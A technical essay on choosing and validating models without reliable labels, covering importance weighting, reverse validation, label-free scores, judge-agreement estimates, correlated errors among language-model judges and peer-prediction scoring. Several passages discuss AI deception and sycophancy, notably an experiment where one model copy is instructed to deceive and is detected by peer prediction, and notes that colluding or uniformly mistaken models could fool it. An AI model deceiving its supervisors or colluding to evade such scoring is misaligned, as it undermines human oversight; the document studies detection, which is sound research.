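Suppose the company's 1,000 labelled questions include 120 hard ones instead of 100, and model A gets exactly 5% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones wrong. Its weighted error is 35.1%, well above the true 29.5%. The average weight is 1.133 and $\eta$ is −0.4175, so the correction is −0.4175 × 0.133, or −5.6 points, which brings the estimate back to 29.5%. With many different weights, the correction removes only part of the noise. The correction multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the weights and the weighted losses.

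The same correction can make the score far too high or too low, because $\eta$ divides by the variance of the weights. If the weights were correct, this would do little harm, since a small variance would also keep their average very close to 1. But weights estimated by a classifier can be nearly constant and still have an average that isn't 1. Suppose they average 1.05 with a standard deviation of 0.001, and the weighted losses have a standard deviation of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.1 with the weights. Then $\eta$ is −40 and the correction is −40 × 0.05 = −2. A candidate with a weighted error of 30% gets a score of −170%, and DEV selects it because it picks the lowest score. Weights become nearly constant when a model's features look alike in source and target, which is what many adaptation methods aim for.

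Computing weights from features also changes the assumption. You and colleagues describe the estimate as still unbiased, but this requires examples with the same features to have the same label distribution in source and target. *Hidden Covariate Shift* (Bouvier, Very and colleagues, 2019) states this condition explicitly and argues that matching source and target features does not by itself ensure it.

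For example, if model A's features don't distinguish easy questions from hard ones, the classifier can't separate the company's questions from the customers'. It gives every question a weight of 1, so A's score is 8.5%, the same as without weighting. In You and colleagues' own tests, DEV's choices were almost as good as oracle selection. But Salvador, Fatras and colleagues later found in *A Reproducible and Realistic Evaluation of Partial Domain Adaptation Methods* (2022) that DEV sometimes chose very poor models.

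### When human labels go wrong on hard questions

People overseeing a capable model can often reliably check its answers to easy questions but not to hard ones. If they label only what they can check, the source has no hard questions and reweighting can't help. If they label the hard questions anyway, the weights exist but some of the labels are wrong. This breaks the covariate shift assumption in a different way, because the labelling rule (how labels depend on inputs) in the source is no longer the one the user wants to apply in the target.

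A correct weight would have to account for both differences:

$$\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)} = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\cdot\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

Unlabelled examples are enough to estimate the first ratio on the right. The second compares how the true label $y$ and the source label depend on the input, and estimating it generally requires true labels for the target. Some special cases need less. Sugiyama and colleagues show that weighting by label frequency works if only the label frequencies change and the inputs that go with each label stay the same. The user then has to know or estimate how often each label occurs in the target. Mistakes that people make only on hard questions don't fit this pattern.

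Weighting can make such mistakes more harmful. Suppose the company's questions have yes-or-no answers, and its labellers are right on all the easy questions but wrong on 30% of the hard ones. Model A has learned the same misconceptions. It is wrong on 40% of the hard questions, including all those the labellers got wrong, so it disagrees with the labels on only 10%. Model B is wrong on a different 25%, so it disagrees with the labels on those and on the 30% the labellers got wrong, 55% in total.

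| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True error on the target | 29.5% | 20.5% |
| Unweighted disagreement with the labels | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| Weighted disagreement with the labels | 8.5% | 41.5% |

Model A's lead grows from 9 points to 33 because the weights emphasise the questions with wrong labels. Collecting more labels from the same people would only make the company more confident in the worse model.

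If the labellers' mistakes were random, they would do less damage. The weighted comparison would still favour B on average, but B's lead on hard questions would shrink from 15 points to 6.

There is evidence that weak supervisors get worse on unfamiliar data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine. They trained a small image model on clear photographs, had it label corrupted ones, and trained a stronger model on those labels. For 11 of 19 kinds of corruption, the stronger model was less accurate than its supervisor. Corrupting a photograph doesn't change its correct label, but it makes the supervisor's labels less accurate.

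Jeon and colleagues also use weights, but apply them to supervisors rather than examples. The strong model learns how much to rely on each of several weak supervisors as it trains. This can help when some supervisors handle the new data better than others, but it helps much less when they all make the same mistake.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained stronger reward models on a weaker model's preference labels, then tested them on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as harmlessness. In one case, the stronger model beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on held-out data from the training dataset but by only 0.52 on another dataset. The datasets contain different prompts and responses, and the people who labelled them had different instructions and standards. Weights on the inputs could in principle correct only for the differences in prompts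 and responses.

### Weighting comparisons for a changing policy

Reward models for language models seem well suited to importance weighting. The human comparisons cover responses from an initial policy. As training changes the policy, its responses become less like the ones people judged, and the reward model becomes less reliable. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this as covariate shift. If $\pi_1$ is the initial policy and $\pi_i$ the current one, the weight of a comparison between responses $a$ and $b$ to prompt $s$ is

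$$w = \frac{\pi_i(a\mid s)\,\pi_i(b\mid s)}{\pi_1(a\mid s)\,\pi_1(b\mid s)}$$

A language model computes the probability of any response, so these weights can be calculated without training a classifier to estimate them. A standard language model also gives every response some probability, so the weights always exist. But a response's probability is a product over its words or word fragments, so small differences multiply into very large weights, a problem that also affects policy evaluation from logged data.

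To control the noise, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014, and used a second technique to limit large weights. The result is close to no weighting, and they acknowledge that this brings back some bias.

They used the weights to retrain the reward model during policy training, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. In a summarisation test with one run per method, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons with reference summaries, and their full method won 71.7%. But the full method also changes the penalty that keeps the policy close to an earlier version of itself. With that change alone, the win rate was 67.5%, so the weights may account for only a small part of the gain. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to unlabelled responses from the current policy,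 without using weights.

Both papers use the shift to improve training. No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to use importance weights to validate reward models or models trained on weak labels, although the calculation would be simple. A researcher could hold out some human comparisons, weight them by the formula above, and measure how often each candidate reward model agrees with them. If the weights are mild enough, this would estimate how well each candidate predicts human judgements of the current policy's responses. It would not measure whether those judgements are correct, and they would become less accurate if the policy learned to write persuasive wrong answers.

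## Can a method be checked by running it backwards, or by agreement between judges?

Importance weights computed from inputs can't correct for a difference between source and target in how labels depend on those inputs. *Cross Validation Framework to Choose Amongst Models and Datasets for Transfer Learning* (Zhong, Fan and colleagues, 2010) tries to handle both this difference and differences in the inputs themselves. It uses density-ratio weights for the inputs, and reverse validation to measure how well a model has captured the target's labelling rule. In reverse validation, the user trains a second model on target data labelled by the first model, then tests the second model on the source data, which has true labels.

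### Training there and back

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) uses a variant of this procedure to choose settings for a network whose features look alike in source and target. In one of its experiments, the source was labelled book reviews and the target was unlabelled reviews of kitchen appliances. For each combination of hyperparameters, the steps are:

1. Set aside 10% of the book reviews, with their labels, and 10% of the kitchen reviews.
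2. Train an outward classifier on the other book reviews, with labels, and the other kitchen reviews, without labels.
3. Use the outward classifier to label the kitchen reviews.
4. Run the same algorithm in the opposite direction, treating the kitchen labels as true and the book reviews as unlabelled. This gives a return classifier.
5. Test the return classifier on the book reviews from step 1, using their true labels.

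The user picks the combination with the lowest error in step 5. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes a version that splits the data into several parts, holds out each in turn and averages the errors. It also notes that Bruzzone and Marconcini proposed a similar method called circular validation.

The procedure takes a lot of compute because, as Musgrave and colleagues point out, it trains two models for every usable one. It also compares whole training runs, so the user needs another validator to pick a checkpoint within a run. Bouvier and colleagues describe a reverse step for covariate shift that takes less compute. If a hard question had a weight of 7 in the forward run, it gets a weight of 1/7 in the reverse run, and the second training run is an ordinary weighted fit.

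The return score is useful only if bad target labels would have lowered it. For that, the return classifier should learn about book reviews only through the labels on kitchen reviews, but in practice it can also get information from the true book labels. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* reports better accuracy when the return classifier starts from the outward classifier's weights. The outward classifier learned from the true book labels, so part of a good return score may come from them.

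Random mistakes may also have little effect on the return score. If 20% of the kitchen labels are wrong at random, the correct labels still outnumber the wrong ones for every kind of review, so a classifier with enough data can learn the right rule. The return score might then be nearly the same as for a candidate that labelled 95% of the reviews correctly.

*Gotta Adapt 'Em All* (Tran, Sohn and colleagues, 2018) reports a case where the return score ranked two methods in the wrong order. The task was to recognise office objects in webcam pictures, using labelled product photos from Amazon.

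| Source of the webcam labels | Accuracy on webcam pictures | Return accuracy on product photos |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial method | 72.33% | 66.21% |
| Their improved method | 77.38% | 58.57% |
| True labels | 100% | 46.43% |

The true labels gave the worst return score. Tran and colleagues attribute this to deep networks sometimes benefiting from noisy labels. Another possible explanation is that labels from a network trained on product photos reflect the patterns in those photos, so a classifier trained on those labels does well when tested on product photos. The score would then favour models that had adapted less. The test was also simplified, because the return classifier was trained without adaptation.

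They replaced the return network with a simpler method that labels each source picture according to the five most similar target pictures. On a car-recognition task, settings chosen this way were mostly close to those chosen with five labelled pictures per car model, but in one case they lowered accuracy by 4.7 points. *Sample-to-Sample Correspondence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) reports better results with the original form of reverse validation, which matched the best available settings in most of its image tests.

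### Two mistakes that cancel

Reverse validation can also give a perfect score to a model that is always wrong. Suppose a hospital's old scanner shows healthy tissue at a brightness of 20 and diseased tissue at 40. The new scanner prints negatives, so healthy tissue appears at 80 and diseased tissue at 60. Half the scans from each machine show disease.

One candidate method adapts by subtracting 40 from the values in the new scans, which makes the averages match. This moves healthy tissue from 80 to 40, which the method labels diseased, and diseased tissue from 60 to 20, which it labels healthy.

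On the return trip, the method learns from these labels that 80 means diseased and 60 means healthy. It shifts the old scans up by 40 to match the new ones. Healthy tissue moves from 20 to 60, so the method labels it healthy, and diseased tissue moves from 40 to 80, so the method labels it diseased. The return score is 100% because the second reversal undoes the first.

A candidate that correctly turned the negatives back into positives might get a lower return score than one that is wrong about every patient, and a hospital choosing by return score would then pick the wrong one. Suppose the correct candidate mislabels 10% of scans in each direction and the two sets of mistakes are independent. A scan comes back with the correct label if both directions get it right or both get it wrong, so the return score is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%.

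### A round trip for rewards

The same idea could apply to reward learning. A researcher might infer a reward from human demonstrations, train a policy on it, and record what the policy does. The researcher would then use the same method to infer a second reward from those recordings, and compare the two rewards. Comparing how they rank behaviours would be better than comparing their values, since different reward functions can favour the same behaviour.

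A mismatch would be a useful warning that the method may need more demonstrations than it had, or that the policy may not have learned to score well on the first reward.

A match would be much weaker evidence. Suppose people demonstrate putting a block in a bin, and the method infers a reward for opening the gripper above the bin. The trained policy opens its gripper above the bin every time, but in 40% of attempts it has already dropped the block. The recordings of the policy include these failures, so they fit the gripper reward better than a reward for getting the block into the bin. The method infers the gripper reward again, and the two rewards match perfectly even though the robot often fails at the task.

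Reverse validation ends with a comparison against true labels, whereas here both rewards are inferences. The second inference is also easier than the first, because many methods assume that the demonstrator is trying to score well on some reward. People fit that assumption only roughly, since they have habits and make slips, but a trained policy fits it by design. If someone always walks round the left side of a table out of habit, the method may infer a reward for keeping left. It would then easily recover that reward from a policy trained to keep left.

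### Scores computed from a model's own outputs

Some validators need neither labels nor a second model, because they use only the candidate's predictions or features on the target. Let $p_i$ be the probabilities that a classifier gives to the $C$ possible labels for target example $i$. The entropy of a prediction measures how undecided it is:

$$H(p_i) = -\sum_{j=1}^{C} p_{ij}\log p_{ij}$$

The entropy of a model's prediction is zero when one label has all the probability. The entropy validator averages this entropy over the $N$ target examples and picks the model with the lowest average, on the assumption that accurate models are usually confident. But a model that confidently gives every example the same label gets a perfect score.

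Information maximization corrects for this by also requiring variety. If $\bar p$ is the average of all the predictions, the score is

$$\text{IM} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i)$$

Predictions score high only if they are confident and spread evenly over the labels. Musgrave and colleagues propose the nuclear norm, a validator with a similar aim. It is the sum of the singular values of the $N \times C$ table of predictions.

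Soft neighborhood density uses the model's features instead of its predictions. After scaling each feature vector $f_i$ to length 1, the user computes how similar each example is to every other and turns the similarities into probabilities:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{e^{f_i\cdot f_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{f_i\cdot f_k/\tau}}, \qquad \text{SND} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} s_{ij}\log s_{ij}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much more weight close neighbours get than distant ones. The score is high when each example has many close neighbours, which can indicate that the features form clear groups. But it is highest when every example has the same features, even though the model then can't tell any two examples apart.

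The table shows the scores for four invented models on 100 scans, half of which show disease. The model that calls every scan healthy gives all of them identical features, and each of the other models has features that form two tight groups of 50. The temperature is low.

| Model | Accuracy | Entropy (lower is better) | Information maximization | Nuclear norm | Soft neighborhood density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
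| Always right, fully confident | 100% | 0 | 0.69 | 14.1 | 3.9 |
| Right 90% of the time, 90% confident | 90% | 0.33 | 0.37 | 12.7 | 3.9 |
| Calls every scan healthy | 50% | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 4.6 |
| Swaps healthy and diseased | 0% | 0 | 0.69 | 14.1 | 3.9 |

Information maximization and the nuclear norm detect the model that labels everything healthy. But none of the four scores distinguishes the model that is always right from the one that is always wrong, because the scores don't depend on which group is called healthy.

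Requiring varied predictions is also a mistake when the target varies little. If only 5% of the scans are diseased, a perfect classifier has an information maximization score of 0.20, while one that confidently splits the scans in half at random scores 0.69.

Information maximization measures the mutual information between an example and its label, meaning how much the label depends on which example the model saw. Language models usually produce text, with no short list of labels and probabilities. Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, shows how to estimate the same quantity by asking a model questions repeatedly. The user first records its answer to one question. They then count how many further tries at that question it takes to get the answer again ($n_{\text{same}}$), and how many randomly drawn questions it takes ($n_{\text{other}}$). The score is

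$$h(n_{\text{other}}-1) - h(n_{\text{same}}-1), \qquad h(m) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{m}, \quad h(0) = 0$$

Robertson proves that the score's average equals the mutual information between question and answer, provided the tries are independent. If a model consistently answers yes to half the questions and no to the rest, $n_{\text{same}}$ is always 1 and the average score is 0.69. A model that says yes whenever the question has an even number of words can get the same score, because its answers also depend on the question.

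### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Several judges provide more information than one. Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. They are right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is $a = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. This rearranges to

$$2a - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

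One equation isn't enough to find two accuracies, but three judges give three equations. Say judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of $2a-1$ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve judge 1 and dividing by the third gives

$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

so $2p_1 - 1$ is 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3, without anyone looking up a correct answer.

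The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make the accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%. Judges who are usually wrong agree exactly as often as judges who are usually right, so the user has to assume that these judges do better than chance. The reversed scans had the same ambiguity.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) credits Platanios and colleagues (2014) with equations of this kind. Statisticians have estimated raters' error rates from their answers alone since Dawid and Skene's work in 1979. The method is attractive for validation because the candidates can serve as the judges. If it worked, it would give each candidate's actual accuracy, and so could certify the candidates as well as rank them.

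### When judges make the same mistakes

The calculation relies heavily on independent errors. Suppose three judges are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. Shared errors make them agree more often, and the calculation treats the extra agreement as accuracy. The estimated accuracy $\hat p$ satisfies

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2 = (2p-1)^2 + \rho\,\big[1 - (2p-1)^2\big]$$

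| True accuracy | Estimate if ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 72% | 82% | 89% |
| 70% | 70% | 79% | 85% | 91% |
| 90% | 90% | 92% | 94% | 96% |

Three judges who do no better than a coin toss can look 89% accurate if they usually go wrong on the same questions. The accuracy estimates also bunch together, which makes it harder to tell good judges from bad ones.

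Unequal correlations between judges' errors can reverse their ranking. Suppose judges 1 and 2 are each right 70% of the time with an error correlation of 0.5, while judge 3 is right 90% of the time and makes independent errors. Judges 1 and 2 agree on 79% of questions, and each agrees with judge 3 on 66%. The calculation estimates an accuracy of 88% for judges 1 and 2 and 71% for judge 3, so it ranks the best judge last because that judge doesn't share the others' errors.

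Adding the correlations to the equations as unknowns doesn't solve the problem, because three judges then give three equations with six unknowns. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) does not assume independence, and so derives only a range of possible values from the data. For example, when two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If they agree 74% of the time, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 13%, if they are wrong every time they agree, to 87%, if they are right every time they agree, and the agreement rate alone can't narrow that range.

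How much this matters depends on how often real judges are wrong together. Language models now do much of this judging, and their errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a second collection of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

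Kim and colleagues also used the strongest model from each company to grade the rest. Each grader overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. It underrated stronger models, which received no credit for questions the grader got wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average error correlation was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges who would be equally informative:

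$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

For nine judges the result is 2.2, and adding more judges with this correlation would never raise it above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with about 94% for independent judges. Neither weighting the judges by accuracy nor using Dawid and Skene's method closed more than 11% of such gaps, even with access to the correct answers.

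The correct answer in this test was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree on. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible readings. But groups of human annotators did better on the same measure, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three datasets.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on the kind of comparison that reward models learn from. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On comparisons about safety, the same three were only 71% accurate on average, with a correlation of 0.60. With those averages, the formula above implies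 that estimating accuracy from agreement alone would give about 91%.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't help. The average correlation was 0.42 between top models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. Mixing strong and weak judges helped, since the correlation between a top model and a small open one was only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six top ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the agreement equations need three judges whose errors are all independent, and errors are still correlated within each group.

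The pattern extends to other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Asking one model repeatedly adds even less information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model carried as much information as one or two independent ones, and a statistical model that ignored this underestimated error rates.

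One possible fix is to get another answer from a language model and look only at the agreement that this answer doesn't explain. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) found in tests that labels generated by language models generally remained dependent on one another even when such an answer was known.

### Paying for answers that predict other answers

Economists have studied the related problem of how to pay people for honest reports that nobody can verify. Their solution, peer prediction, pays each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's. In the original result by Miller and colleagues (2005), as summarised in *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), honesty pays best if everyone starts from the same beliefs about how reports relate to each other and the others report honestly. But many other outcomes are also stable, and ones in which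 nobody reports anything informative can pay just as well.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004, reduces the reward for that kind of empty agreement. Each person gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. An answer's score is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share, so people score well by giving answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. If everyone gives the same answer and expects everyone else to, the ratio is 1 and the score is zero.

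*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses this payment as the reward to train language models not to echo the user's opinion. It shows that honest reporting gets a higher reward on average over many questions, but not necessarily on each one. Suppose people predict an even split between two answers, but 90% give the one the user favours. Always repeating the user's view gets a reward of log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. Honest reporting, which gives the other answer 10% of the time, gets 0.37 on average.

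Human feedback often consists of rankings. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) designed a simpler payment for this case in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*. Each judge earns more the more pairs they put in the same order as one randomly chosen peer. Chen, Feng and colleagues prove that honest ranking is the best strategy under a broad class of models of how judges' opinions are related. Such a payment could discourage careless or dishonest ranking, but it wouldn't remove a preference that all the judges honestly share, such as one for longer answers.

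Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to both scoring and training language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, the expert, estimates how likely each answer is. If $A_s$ is the answer to be scored and $A_t$ is another model's answer, the score is

$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

averaged over the other answers and over any additional experts. Suppose the expert gives another model's answer a probability of 25% at first, and 60% after reading $A_s$. Then $A_s$ earns log(0.60/0.25), or 0.88. An answer that leaves the probability at 25% earns nothing, and a misleading one can earn a negative score. The expert doesn't have to solve the problem itself. It only has to recognise that one answer makes another more likely.

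In the main experiment, four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model answered questions from 85 subjects, with one copy instructed to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score, and it regained most of the lost accuracy. Training on quality ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

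They also tested how well the scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's ratings did worse than guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the model was more than 100 times the expert's size.

These results concern deception, which is a narrower problem than error. In the theory, a model is honest if it reports its own answer, even if that answer is wrong. The theory also covers only models that deviate one at a time, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. In the training experiment, three of the four participants were honest copies of the same model, so the deceptive answers differed from the rest. If all four had made the same mistake, each wrong answer would have helped the expert predict the others and received a high score.

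## Do these validators pick good models, and did papers use the ones they named?

Most of the label-free validators described so far come from unsupervised domain adaptation, where a model learns from labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. This field offers the clearest evidence on how well they work. Its researchers share a few image datasets and often publish their code. The datasets include target labels, so an auditor can measure how well a validator chooses models and check whether a paper used the validator it named.

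### What the papers named and what their code did

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tested whether these validators pick good models and checked whether papers used the ones they named. They collected 49 papers on adapting image models, all accepted at leading conferences between 2015 and 2021, and compared the text with the code for the 35 that had official code.

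| Way of choosing models | Papers that name it | Code that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| True labels of all target examples | 0 | 30 |
| True labels of some target examples | 3 | 2 |
| True target labels plus a consistency score | 0 | 1 |
| Source accuracy, alone or with another term | 2 | 1 |
| Entropy of target predictions | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse validation | 2 | 0 |
| Importance-weighted cross-validation | 2 | 0 |
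| Deep embedded validation (DEV) | 2 | 0 |

Of the 35 code bases, 33 used target labels. Only 11 papers named a validator. The text and the code agreed in two cases, and both papers had said that they used some target labels. Six papers named reverse validation, importance weighting or DEV, but the code for five of them used target labels and the code for the sixth used entropy.

These mismatches may not be deliberate, because a researcher chooses first between hyperparameter settings and then between the checkpoints of a run, and a paper may describe only one of those choices. Salvador and colleagues reviewed six published methods for a related problem and found that all six used target labels for at least one of the two. Two of the six papers named importance-weighted cross-validation as the method for setting hyperparameters, but their code picked the checkpoint by its true target accuracy.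 Even with that validator, a user without labels could not reproduce their results.

According to You and colleagues, the organisers of VisDA, a challenge on adapting models from synthetic to real pictures, could not publish the test labels, and the synthetic pictures were too different from the real ones to be much use for choosing models. The organisers compromised by releasing a labelled validation set of a third kind of picture.

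### The lead over an old baseline

Papers in this field often compare new methods with DANN, the domain-adversarial network from 2015, and the leads they report over it grew almost every year. For each year, Musgrave and colleagues took the task with the largest average lead. On Office31, which has pictures of 31 kinds of office object, that lead grew from 2.2 points in 2016 to 15.7 in 2021. On OfficeHome, which has 65 kinds of object, it grew from 4.0 points in 2017 to 20.3 in 2021.

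Few of these papers had rerun DANN, so its scores may have reflected old and limited tuning. Musgrave and colleagues reimplemented algorithms from 20 papers and tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and task. They used target labels to choose the best settings for each algorithm, then scored those settings on other target pictures.

| Largest lead of the best algorithm, in points | Office31 | OfficeHome |
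|---|---|---|
| Over DANN, in 2021 papers | 15.7 | 20.3 |
| Over DANN, after retuning | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| Over a model without adaptation, in 2021 papers | 26.5 | 32.5 |
| Over a model without adaptation, after retuning | 16.4 | 12.7 |

The task with the largest lead sometimes changed after retuning. The reported 20.3-point lead came from adapting product photos to artworks, where the best retuned algorithm beat DANN by only 3.5 points. Averaged over each dataset's tasks, the best algorithm beat DANN by 2.0 points on Office31 and 4.1 on OfficeHome. Seven algorithms did worse on OfficeHome than the source-only model, which is trained on source pictures without adaptation.

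Musgrave and colleagues note that their results are lower than papers typically report, and give three reasons. They held out a fifth of the pictures, which left less training data. They scored models on target pictures the models had never seen, while most papers score them on the same unlabeled target pictures used in training. They also averaged accuracy over categories instead of over pictures, so rare categories counted as much as common ones. The last two changes together lowered average accuracy by 1.0 point on Office31 and 1.4 points on OfficeHome.

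These changes affect DANN as well as its rivals, so they probably explain little of why the leads shrank. A more serious objection is that every algorithm had to use the same optimizer, batch size and learning-rate schedule. Musgrave and colleagues acknowledge that some algorithms may need other settings to perform at their best.

### A test on 1.36 million data points

The retuned comparison still used target labels to choose models. To test model selection without those labels, Musgrave and colleagues collected 1.36 million data points from 11 tasks. Each data point contains a validator's score for a model during training, along with the model's source accuracy and true target accuracy. The validators were information maximization, DEV and soft neighborhood density. Better models tended to get lower soft neighborhood density scores, so the researchers also tested that validator with its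 sign reversed.

None of the scores tracked accuracy well across all the tasks pooled together. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen models, averaged over the 11 tasks. The filter removes every model whose source accuracy is below 98% of the source-only model's.

| Validator | No filter | With filter | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information maximization | 68.2% | 68.7% | 82.6% |
| DEV | 3.1% | 67.5% | 82.4% |
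| Soft neighborhood density | 3.2% | 3.2% | 82.2% |
| Soft neighborhood density, reversed | 44.2% | 63.8% | 82.2% |

On each of the 11 tasks, DEV without the filter chose a model that did no better than guessing. Its correction can give an extreme score to a model whose weights are nearly constant. DEV still ordered the pool moderately well. Its rank correlation with target accuracy was positive on every task and averaged 0.40.

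The filter made DEV usable, but models selected with DEV still scored 15 points below the best available models, and those selected with information maximization scored 14 points below. On most tasks, these gaps were larger than the best algorithm's lead over DANN, so the choice of validator mattered more than the choice between a new algorithm and an old one.

Even these results make the validators look better than they should, because Musgrave and colleagues made two choices that a user without target labels could not make. They set the 98% threshold by looking at the source accuracy of the models with the best target accuracy, and they reversed the density score after seeing how it related to target accuracy.

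Losses were smaller when the validator chose only the settings and checkpoint for a fixed algorithm. With the filter in place, DEV lost 3.3 points on average with minimum class confusion (MCC), an algorithm that discourages predictions split between categories. With another algorithm, residual transfer networks, DEV lost between 1.4 and 67.0 points depending on the task. A loss can also be small because the algorithm has little effect. Information maximization lost only 1.2 points with batch spectral penalization, an algorithm that hardly changed the source-only model's accuracy on OfficeHome.

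### A ranking of validators

In a 2022 follow-up, Musgrave and colleagues tested 35 versions of eight validators on a million checkpoints from ten algorithms and 31 tasks. They left out reverse validation, which can't score single checkpoints, so neither of their studies measures how well it works.

They ranked the validators by a weighted rank correlation between validator score and true accuracy, which gives more weight to checkpoints near the top on either measure. A perfect validator gets 100. The table gives the average for the best version of each validator on Office31 and OfficeHome.

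| Validator | Weighted rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out source pictures | 86.7 |
| DEVN, which is DEV with rescaled weights | 81.2 |
| ClassAMI | 75.9 |
| Nuclear norm | 60.6 |
| Entropy | 47.0 |
| DEV | 30.1 |
| ClassSS | 13.6 |
| Soft neighborhood density | −74.6 |

ClassAMI and ClassSS both group pictures by their features. ClassAMI measures how well the groups match the model's predicted labels, while ClassSS measures only how distinct the groups are. ClassAMI's correlation was 75.9 when source and target pictures were grouped together, but −21.3 with target pictures alone.

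Source accuracy, the simplest validator, was the best on average for six of the ten algorithms, but it failed on DomainNet126, a larger collection of photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches. There it gave its highest score to the source-only model from which adaptation started. A user who followed it would have ended up with a model no better than that one, missing the 6.9 points that DANN's best runs would have gained.

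MCC with ClassAMI did much better, reaching 60.9% on DomainNet126, where the best MCC runs averaged 61.6%. Across all tasks except one outlier, the best validator for each algorithm lost 1.7 to 6.3 points. Musgrave and colleagues identified these pairs using the true results on the same tasks, so losses on a new task should be larger.

### When some categories are missing from the target

Salvador and colleagues studied partial domain adaptation, in which the target contains only some of the source's categories. For example, the source may have 65 kinds of object and the target only 25 of them, and the user doesn't know which 25. This is a problem for validators that assume the two domains are similar, and for methods that try to match all of one domain to all of the other.

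They tested seven methods, including a source-only model, on OfficeHome and VisDA. The table shows the average accuracy of three of the methods under different ways of choosing a model. JUMBOT and MPOT pair source pictures with target pictures while leaving some unmatched, and BA3US adds source pictures to the target batches.

| Method and dataset | Source accuracy | Entropy | DEV | Soft neighborhood density | 100 target labels | All target labels |
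|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPOT, OfficeHome | 66.2 | 64.5 | 61.4 | 46.9 | 73.1 | 77.3 |
| JUMBOT, OfficeHome | 62.9 | 74.6 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| BA3US, OfficeHome | 68.3 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 75.4 | 75.2 | 76.0 |
| MPOT, VisDA | 70.0 | 74.6 | 61.6 | 78.4 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| JUMBOT, VisDA | 60.6 | 62.4 | 59.9 | 77.7 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| BA3US, VisDA | 55.1 | 65.6 | 58.4 | 51.1 | 67.4 | 67.7 |

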